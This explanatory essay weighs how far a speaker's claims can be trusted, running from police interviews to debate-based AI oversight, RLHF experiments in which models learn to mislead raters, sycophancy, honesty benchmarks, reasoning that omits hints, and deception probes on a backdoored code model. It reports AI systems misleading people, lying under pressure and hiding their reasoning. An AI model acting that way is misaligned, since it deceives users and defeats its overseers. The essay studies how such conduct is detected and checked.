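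In 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the strategic use of evidence with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained trainees. If each group was equally accurate with liars and truth tellers, a trained interviewer was about 5.8 times as likely to believe a truth teller as a liar, and an untrained one about 1.3 times as likely. Someone who is 80% confident that a speaker is honest should therefore become 96% confident if a trained interviewer believes the speaker, and 84% confident if an untrained one does.

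Researchers have since pooled experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, but *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a review of whether such methods are ready for practical use, counts only eight studies of the technique. It still rates the technique as by far the most promising for human interviewers, at least for long investigations of a single suspect. The technique would be useless for screening airport passengers, because the interviewer needs reliable information about the event before she starts.

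The questioner's information also has to be correct. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, a study of police interviews, cites research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions by innocent suspects and to fewer confessions by guilty ones. *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, which tested different ways of disclosing evidence, treats the suspect's beliefs about what the interviewer knows as central to the technique. For example, a liar who suspects that there was a camera at the station will mention having been there.

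The woman could use the technique herself. She could call the bank that supposedly holds the stranger's client money, learn what she can, and then ask him where the money is without mentioning the call. If she knows only what he tells her, she can still ask hard questions, but she has little to compare his answers with.

### Two advocates and a judge

An opponent can supply what the listener doesn't know. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using this to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people judging them. In their debate game:

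1. Two AI systems see the same question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

Neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

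One of their examples, here with smaller numbers, shows why refuting could be easier. There are 168 prime numbers up to 1,000, but Alice says there are 169. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and whether that number is prime. Alice has to come up with a new lie in every round, while Bob only has to point out where it is.

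This is Yudkowsky's argument about lies that spread, with the addition of an opponent who traces the lies. Bob wins because he knows the right count for each half, so an opponent needs that kind of knowledge. The debate also has to end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if no one ever reveals the coin.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a third program, the judge. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was credited with whichever wrong digit worked best. When the liar didn't have to commit, the honest debater won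 only 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Commitment helps because a liar who can wait to see the evidence can fit his story to it, as a suspect might in a police interview. But the debaters could only choose which pixels to show and could not fake one.

### What a lone advocate is worth

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser will be right 50% of the time, and she can do better only if she already knows something or if arguments for right answers look different from arguments for wrong ones. Comparing these judges with judges who get no help shows what the adviser's arguments add. The woman's meeting with the stranger has the same structure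 as consultancy, and so does an ordinary conversation between one person and one AI model, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran both set-ups with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters and consultants were AI models that could read the story. The judges couldn't, but a tool marked which quotations came from the story.

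| Set-up | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

For AI judges, 54% accuracy means that the consultant convinced them only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If it convinced them 84% of the time when right, for example, it also convinced them 76% of the time when wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. In debate, the true side won 76% of the time and the false side 24%, a ratio of 3.2. For human judges in debate, the ratio was 7.3.

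Human judges learned a good deal even from a lone consultant, probably because they could trust the marked quotations. Their most common error in consultancy was failing to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer, whereas in debate an opponent could supply them. Letting human judges ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy, which suggests that an informed opponent had already exposed most of what an uninformed questioner could.

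Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and picking the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. With an AI judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, led to less accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models had already learned in training to argue well for right answers, so consultants had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

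They expected the result to depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which it was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this more widely on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate clearly made judges more accurate than they were alone when the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. It helped a little or not at all on questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, which involved no hidden article. Verdicts were again more accurate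 when the debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was small.

In another comparison, the consultant argued for the answer it would have given if asked directly, so it was roughly like an honest speaker who can be mistaken. On the questions without an article or picture, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. A judge who knows this success rate should therefore still be about 84% confident in the consultant's answer after it convinces her. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges noticed its wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected more of its right ones.

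### When the judge starts out wrong

These two studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and only one had human judges. Later experiments have tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and about half of these people started with a false belief about the subject. The table shows how accurate the judges were before and after the debates.

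| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | people | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | not tested |

In both studies, people became more accurate after debates but not after consultancy. A lone consultant did the most harm to people who were already well informed. In the COVID-19 study, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy but rose from 64% to 71% after debate.

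The debaters in the 2026 study were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies, and they had no source text to quote to the judge with verification. Debate still helped, so such quotations aren't essential. But a judge who is right 58% of the time does only slightly better than chance. When several people's verdicts were combined by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

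Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It clearly helped GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though that could be due to chance, and three small models became less accurate on average. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a verdict, outnumbered copies with the right answer gave it up more often (16.5%) than outnumbered copies with the wrong answer (8.6%). On panels of different models, outnumbered models gave up right answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for copies of one model could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The copies with false beliefs may also have held to them more firmly, since the researchers had told every copy what to believe.

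Whether an opponent helps may depend on how much he knows and whether the judge checks what he says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second model, the critic, said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings, adding the critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take its objections on trust and checked less than it did without the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

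Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. The replies and counter-replies that followed made no measurable difference. If that holds more generally, a single review of the fund by a competent person would help the woman more than a long debate.

An opponent who is right but argues badly may not save the listener from a false argument, as Markopolos found. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocates' skill matters when a judge hears both sides. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, had four AI models write arguments for each side, and asked 20 AI judges to decide. Depending on the judge, stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the best beat the worst in 63% to more than 90% of cases. Each advocate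 was randomly assigned a side, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits of the cases had mattered. These cases had no agreed right answer, so skill may count for less where one side is plainly wrong. Even so, an amateur who is right starts at a disadvantage against a professional fraudster.

### Arguments too long to refute

Bob could refute Alice's false count because he knew which half was wrong. In 2020, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described a harder case, in which a dishonest debater breaks a simple question into a great many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be a flaw somewhere, but he can't find it, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either. If the argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the honest debater has time to check 20, he has a 2% chance of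 finding the false one.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it undermines the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The judge can't solve it by siding with the debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar could say the same about any long, correct argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

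Their solution changes who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable he thinks each one is. The prover must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of her claims. To win, she has to show that a particular probability is wrong, and she doesn't know which ones are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than she does. An honest prover can also win, because she can show that her claims are true.

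The honest prover's guarantee depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change how likely the conclusion is. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them is false. The conclusion is about 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely to be true, but only about 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument with doubts too small for the prover to prove wrong. An argument that needs only 60 of the 100 steps to be true is almost certain to succeed in both cases.

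Some true claims may have only unstable arguments in their favour, or none that the prover can find. A prover defending such a claim will lose, so losing this kind of debate doesn't prove that a claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantees also assume that the question can be broken into parts that people judge correctly. They are mathematical results about debaters who play well, and real debaters may not. In July 2026, the researchers published a revised version that corrects an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

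### From a true claim to an honest speaker

Winning is therefore good evidence of truth under fairly demanding conditions. There must be some evidence that neither side can fake, and the speaker should have to commit to his story before he sees it. Either the opponent must be able to find the flaw or the speaker must be able to defend each part of his case, and the judge must check what they say. The woman could meet several of these conditions by hiring an accountant who has no connection with the stranger and asking the stranger to answer the accountant's objections in writing, supported by records that the accountant can get directly from the bank.

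Even then, a verdict that a claim is true is only indirect evidence that the speaker is honest. Suppose again that honest speakers are right 90% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, and that the listener is at first 80% confident that the speaker is honest. If she judges a debate as well as the people in Khan and colleagues' study, an honest speaker will win about 80% of the time and a dishonest one 50%, so a win should raise her confidence to about 87%. If she never made a mistake, a win would raise it only to 88%, because dishonest speakers would still be defending true claims half the time. Sartre's prisoner, for example, was trying to deceive his captors, but a perfect judge would have ruled in his favour because his comrade really was in the cemetery.

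The verdict is stronger evidence of honesty if dishonest speakers nearly always defend falsehoods. If they always did, a win in the same debate would raise the listener's confidence in the speaker's honesty from 80% to 96%. If the stranger is dishonest, his promise to return the woman's money is almost certainly false. But his intentions are also much like the coin that nobody reveals. Her accountant can check the bank records, but neither man can show her what the stranger intends to do.

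## What an AI system's account of its own intentions shows

Suppose the woman turns the stranger away and considers letting an AI system manage her savings instead. She asks whether it would ever put someone else's interests before hers. It answers no and gives a long, clear explanation. She can't see its intentions any better than she could see the stranger's, and she has two new problems. Its developers have probably trained it on how people react to its answers, and it may be unable to describe its own aims accurately. But experts can question and test copies of the system thousands of times, which nobody could have done with the stranger.

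### Why intentions are hard to check

As with the stranger's promise to return the woman's money, most of the facts that could prove an AI system wrong about its intentions don't exist yet, and some never will. For example, an AI system that says "I would tell you if I made a serious mistake" may never make one, and then nobody will find out whether it was telling the truth.

In a 2008 comment on *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, a reader imagined an AI that can rewrite its own goals and that falsely denies having acquired one that involves eventually destroying all human life. The reader saw no way to catch this lie by checking it against other facts until the AI was actively pursuing the goal, and thought many lies are undetectable without a lie detector or the AI's source code. Source code would help less today than the reader hoped, because a modern model's aims come from training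 rather than from code that programmers write. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read those aims directly from them.

Some existing facts can be evidence of a speaker's intentions. A thief who plans to flee may have bought a plane ticket. If the AI system's developer earns a commission on certain funds, it has a motive to build a system that recommends them, and the woman can ask about the commission. But there are fewer such facts to check. In the earlier example, a lie with a 10% chance of exposure per check went undetected through ten checks about 35% of the time. If a lie about intentions can be checked only twice, it goes undetected 81% of the time, and passing both checks should raise her confidence in the speaker from 80% to only 83%.

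### Whether an AI system can give its word

When people can't check a claim, they often rely on the speaker's word. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) argues that this is different from treating the speaker's words as evidence of what he thinks. Moran compares it to an apology. A man's face may already show beyond doubt that he is sorry, but the person he hurt still wants to hear him say so, because by saying it he acknowledges his remorse and takes responsibility for it. Similarly, someone who tells a listener something takes responsibility for her believing it, and she can expect him to explain and defend it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran holds that the speaker gives her a reason to believe him by accepting this responsibility, and that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

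Moran accepts that some assertions persuade without any assurance from the speaker. A student taken through a proof can see that each step follows, whether or not the teacher believes the conclusion. Similarly, the woman can assess for herself some of the stranger's argument about how his fund makes money. But his promise to return her money and the AI system's statement that it will put her first rest mainly on the speaker's word, however good the arguments around them are.

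Moran's critics doubt that a speaker's word is so different from evidence. Reviewing Moran's 2018 book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Graham asks why an assurance should convince anybody. The best answer he can find for Moran is that the speaker has given the listener a right to complain, and perhaps to punish him, if he can't back up what he said. The speaker probably wouldn't have given the listener that right without good grounds for his claim. Graham notes that someone who overhears the conversation gets the same reason to believe the speaker, just as the threat of speeding fines gives every driver, and not only the police, a reason to expect others to keep to the limit. On this reading, an assurance works much like Spence's signals, and how far it can be trusted depends on the penalty behind it.

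Moran also argues that if words were merely evidence, listeners should distrust them, because speakers produce them to influence what listeners believe. A detective, for example, trusts a footprint less once he learns that somebody left it on purpose. Graham replies that this depends on why the person left it, because people also produce evidence to help others. A listener who doesn't know the speaker's purpose can't tell whether the evidence was meant to help her, and the woman has this problem with both the stranger and the AI system.

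Putriningrum's *The Importance of Sincerity* raises a different objection. Moran allows that people can speak sincerely and spontaneously without understanding themselves very well. But a person who speaks on impulse may not have considered what he is committing himself to. So the listener can't conclude from a statement's sincerity that the speaker will stand by it. She would be unwise to rely on his assurance without also considering things like his tone and how well she knows him.

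An AI system may be unable to give an assurance at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for making an assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that models trained further to give correct answers may meet the first condition but fail the second. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Testimony Gap*. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to accept responsibility for justifying it. In their view, machines can't be responsible for anything, because they can't feel remorse or be fit objects of punishment, and so they can't "stand behind their words".

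Sparrow and Flenady go on to say that a machine's statements give people no reason to believe anything unless some person accepts responsibility for them. That seems too strong. A thermometer accepts no responsibility, but its reading is a good reason to believe that a room is cold, at least for someone who knows that thermometers are reliable. An AI system's statements could be evidence in the same way. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman also questions the assumptions behind the view that conversational AI systems can't testify, because philosophers developed their theories of testimony with human speakers in mind.

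Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that lies, but this deters lying only if the model expects it and acts to avoid it, and an outsider can't easily establish either. A user can do little except stop using the system. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the related point that when someone publicly asserts a claim, readers want him to stake some of his reputation on it.

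If the developer promises to repay any money that its system misuses, the woman can enforce that promise in court. The promise could be worth more to her than anything the system says. But it covers what the system does, and the developer may know little more than she does about what the system intends. The promise is useful partly because she can rely on it without knowing the system's intentions.

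### How training weakens the signal

If an AI system can't make a promise, its reassurances count only as evidence. Suppose 80% of systems mean well, and that before any special training, 90% of the well-meaning systems and 30% of the ill-meaning ones give a reassuring account of their aims. A reassuring account then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If developers train all the systems to reassure people, until 99% of the well-meaning ones and 97% of the ill-meaning ones give such an account, the ratio falls to about 1.02.

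| | Well-meaning systems reassure | Ill-meaning systems reassure | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it means well if it reassures | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 3 | 92% | 36% |
| After training | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 80% | 57% |

A listener learns almost nothing from a reassuring account that a system gives after training, even if all of it is true. An alarming account would still be informative, but few systems would give one (about 1 in 70).

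Training might also change the systems' aims. If it turned half of the ill-meaning systems into well-meaning ones, the listener should be 90% confident in any system before it spoke. But her confidence would come from what she knew about the training, and the system's reassuring account would add almost nothing.

This can happen even if developers don't intend to produce reassurance. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training changes the first model so that it gets higher predicted ratings. The raters usually see only part of what matters. When a model describes its own aims, for example, they see only the description. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about this problem, explains that raters with a partial view may think things are better than they are and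 give the model more approval than it deserves.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that training on those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In later work by Cheng and colleagues, models took whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. A model trained in this way might reassure a user who hopes it is safe and confess harmful plans to one who fears it, so its answer would reveal more about the user than about the model.

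### When approval rewards convincing errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used small models from 2023, one that answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote computer programs. They trained two versions of the first model on predicted human approval. They trained the second to pass two simple tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly relied on a few such tests.

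People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the first model's answers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid everyone more for correct judgments.

| Task | Wrong answers people approved, before → after | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
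|---|---|---|
| Questions, with raters' judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, with general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after the training. If people approved an illustrative 80% of right answers both before and after it, the likelihood ratio of their approval in the first row would fall from about 2.0 to 1.2.

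Training improved the model's arguments in ways that listeners usually take as good signs. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, the evaluator cited the model's invented statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

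Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The model they trained with the experiment's code gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage had about 5,000, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The model that scored it didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

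Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages, a newer model that could handle them, and instructions to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose along with its score. When they removed the missing information again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training as it had in the original experiment, so the cuts don't explain the whole difference. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the other two experiments with the problems fixed. Wen's team replied that many developers cut long texts and that real raters often lack the time to check a long document.

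Both sides agree that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues add that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The two sides disagree about how much ordinary training makes models better at misleading the raters themselves. The 2024 figures are probably too high for questions whose answers the model can find.

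But the flawed set-up is a fairly good model of how developers train a system to talk about its intentions. Raters can't see the system's aims, and the system may not be able to see them either, so the raters have no equivalent of the passage to check its answers against. As in the experiment, raters approve answers mainly because they sound right.

### Lying and lacking self-knowledge

People usually know what they intend, so a false promise from the stranger would almost certainly be a lie. The same may not be true of an AI system, whose false promise could be a sincere mistake. According to Moran, a speaker is sincere if he says what he takes himself to believe, even if he is wrong about what he believes. A man who has repressed his belief that he is a coward speaks sincerely when he denies being one, and would be insincere if, for some reason of his own, he said he was. Moran adds that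 if people were usually wrong about their own beliefs, sincerity might be worthless to listeners.

Suppose AI systems always report their aims as they understand them, and well-meaning systems never mistake their own aims for bad ones. If ill-meaning systems recognise their bad aims 90% of the time, only 10% of them will give a reassuring account. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a reassuring account should raise a listener's confidence that the system means well from 80% to 98%. If ill-meaning systems recognise their bad aims only 20% of the time, 80% of them will sincerely give a reassuring account. The ratio drops to 1.25, and the listener's confidence should rise only from 80% to 83%.

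It is easier to test whether a model lies about facts in the outside world. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty only measure whether a model's answers are correct. An honestly mistaken model fails such a test, and a model that knows the truth may pass even though it would lie if it had a reason to. Their benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe.

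For example, a tester might ask a model in a neutral setting whether a company's product has caused injuries. If the model says it has, the tester then asks it to write to a worried customer as the company's spokesman. If the model tells the customer that nobody has been hurt, the tester counts this as a lie because it contradicts the model's own belief. If the model had said in the neutral setting that nobody had been hurt, the tester would count the same letter as a mistake.

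The test has more than 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types. Some ask about widely known facts, or about facts given to the model privately, along with encouragement to tell the user something else. Others give the model a chance to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or produce disinformation on request. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but readily lied under pressure.

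These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current ones. A more important limit for intentions is that the test relies on a model's own answers in the neutral setting to establish what it believes, which works if the model has no reason to lie there. A system that wanted to hide its aims would have the same reason to lie in both settings and could give the same false answer each time, so the test would find no contradiction. And if the system didn't know its aims, it would have no belief to contradict.

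Researchers have tested models' self-knowledge more directly by controlling what influences an answer and then reading the model's explanation. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and they explained their choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answers into questions and looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

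When Claude had used the hint, its reasoning left it out 75% of the time. If a model that ignored the hint would never mention it, then leaving it out is only about 1.3 times as likely when Claude ignored the hint as when it used it. Someone who had thought there was an even chance that Claude ignored the hint should become only 57% confident after reading reasoning that doesn't mention it. The explanations that left the hint out also tended to be longer, so length was no sign that an explanation was complete. These experiments don't establish whether the models concealed the hint or failed to notice its effect on them.

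Models seem to know some things about themselves that outsiders don't. In a 2024 study, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But this worked only for simple tasks, and predicting how a system would handle someone's life savings is more complex. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

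### Consistency, honesty training and admissions

An AI system's reassurances could still sometimes be good evidence. The system may talk to millions of people, who ask about its aims in different words and for different reasons. A human fraudster who had to answer that many people would sooner or later contradict himself. Suppose each conversation has an independent 1% chance of exposing an ill-meaning system, and a well-meaning one never appears to slip. An ill-meaning system would avoid exposure through 500 conversations only about 0.7% of the time. A listener who had been 80% confident that the system meant well should be 99.8% confident after 500 consistent answers.

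But the conversations are not independent, because the same trained model produces all of the answers. If training has instilled one reassuring account, every copy of the model will repeat it to everyone. Suppose 90% of ill-meaning systems have been trained so thoroughly that they never slip, while the other 10% still slip in 1% of conversations. Then about 90% of ill-meaning systems will get through all 500 conversations, the ratio is only 1.1, and her confidence should rise from 80% to 82%. Agreement between models from different companies is somewhat better evidence, but those models may have been trained on much of the same text and by raters with similar tastes.

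The copies' shared origin also lets a tester check one copy's account against another's. The tester can ask one copy why it would never favour a particular fund, and ask another, without access to the first conversation, why favouring that fund is sensible. If the two give opposite accounts of what they would do, at least one account is false.

Developers can also train systems to be honest instead of reassuring. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being right instead of seeming right. When these models made mistakes, they misled people far less often. Ren and colleagues report that simple methods, including changes to a model's internal activity, improved its honesty on their test. If a system has learned a general habit of saying what it believes, it should also be honest about its intentions.

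Trainers can reward honest answers only where they know the truth. They know whether a program works, and they may know whether a model used a hint, but they usually don't know what the model would do with a client's money in ten years. A system could therefore learn to tell the truth in general, or only about things that people can check. Both kinds of system would do equally well in training, so high scores on checkable questions don't show which kind someone is dealing with.

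An admission that goes against what training rewards is better evidence than a reassurance. Suppose 10% of systems would favour funds that pay their developer a commission. When asked, 20% of the systems with this bias admit it, and 2% of the others wrongly say they have it. An admission is therefore ten times as likely from a system with the bias as from one without it, and raises the chance that the system has the bias from 10% to 53%. A denial lowers that chance only to about 8%.

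The woman should therefore take an admission seriously but not treat it as proof that the system is honest about everything else. The stranger brought up the risks of his fund before she did, and a clever advocate may concede a few points to seem fair. Admissions also become weaker evidence if raters come to reward systems for confessing to small faults, because well-meaning and ill-meaning systems will both learn to do it.

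### What to rely on besides statements

A system's record is evidence that doesn't depend on how the system describes itself. Suppose an ill-meaning system would misuse money in 1% of its tasks, independently each time, and somebody would notice. It would complete 100 tasks without an incident about 37% of the time. If a well-meaning system would always have a clean record, such a record is about 2.7 times as likely from a well-meaning system as from an ill-meaning one, and should raise the woman's confidence from 80% to 92%.

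A track record is weaker evidence when the important situation has never come up. If the system would misuse money only when it controlled a very large sum, a thousand small, honest transactions would not reveal that. Madoff also had a good record for years. An AI system's record may also belong to an older version, since a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

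Testers can check whether an AI system favours its developer without waiting for an important case to arise. They could give it 1,000 invented clients who each have to choose between two equally good funds, then repeat the test with the same clients and funds, except that one fund now pays the developer a commission. If the system recommends that fund to 50% of the clients in the first test and 70% in the second, the commission is influencing it. If the system had said it doesn't favour its developer, that account would be wrong, whether it was lying or didn't know. If the percentage stayed the same, testers would have evidence that the commission doesn't influence its recommendations, which the system's reassurances could not provide.

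Such tests cover only the influences that the testers think of, and 20 versions of one situation may provide little more evidence than one. A result for equally good funds may not hold when the commission fund is slightly worse or the system manages much more money. The tests are most useful when they resemble the job the system will do and when people who don't work for the developer design them.

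The 2008 reader also suggested looking inside the AI. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Anthropic researchers tested one on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. In random pairs of one flawed and one sound program, the probe rated the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues later tried a similar probe on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and it did no better than chance.

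Perhaps those models were mistaken rather than deceptive. A model that has never seen most of a passage may not recognize that its answer is wrong, so a probe would have no knowledge of the truth to find. In that case, the probe could still detect lies and would miss only convincing mistakes. But the result may also mean that deception planted by researchers looks different inside a model from deception that arises in ordinary training. Researchers need examples of real deception to test a probe, and they have few examples of hidden intentions that they didn't create themselves.

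Conduct, tests and internal evidence can mislead for different reasons, so they support one another better than repeated statements from the same model do. None of them shows for certain what a system will do in a situation it has never faced. The woman can also reduce how much she has to know by having an independent bank hold the money, as with the stranger, so that the system can't steal it whatever it intends. The system could still invest the money badly, or in funds that benefit its developer, so she would need to keep checking its choices.
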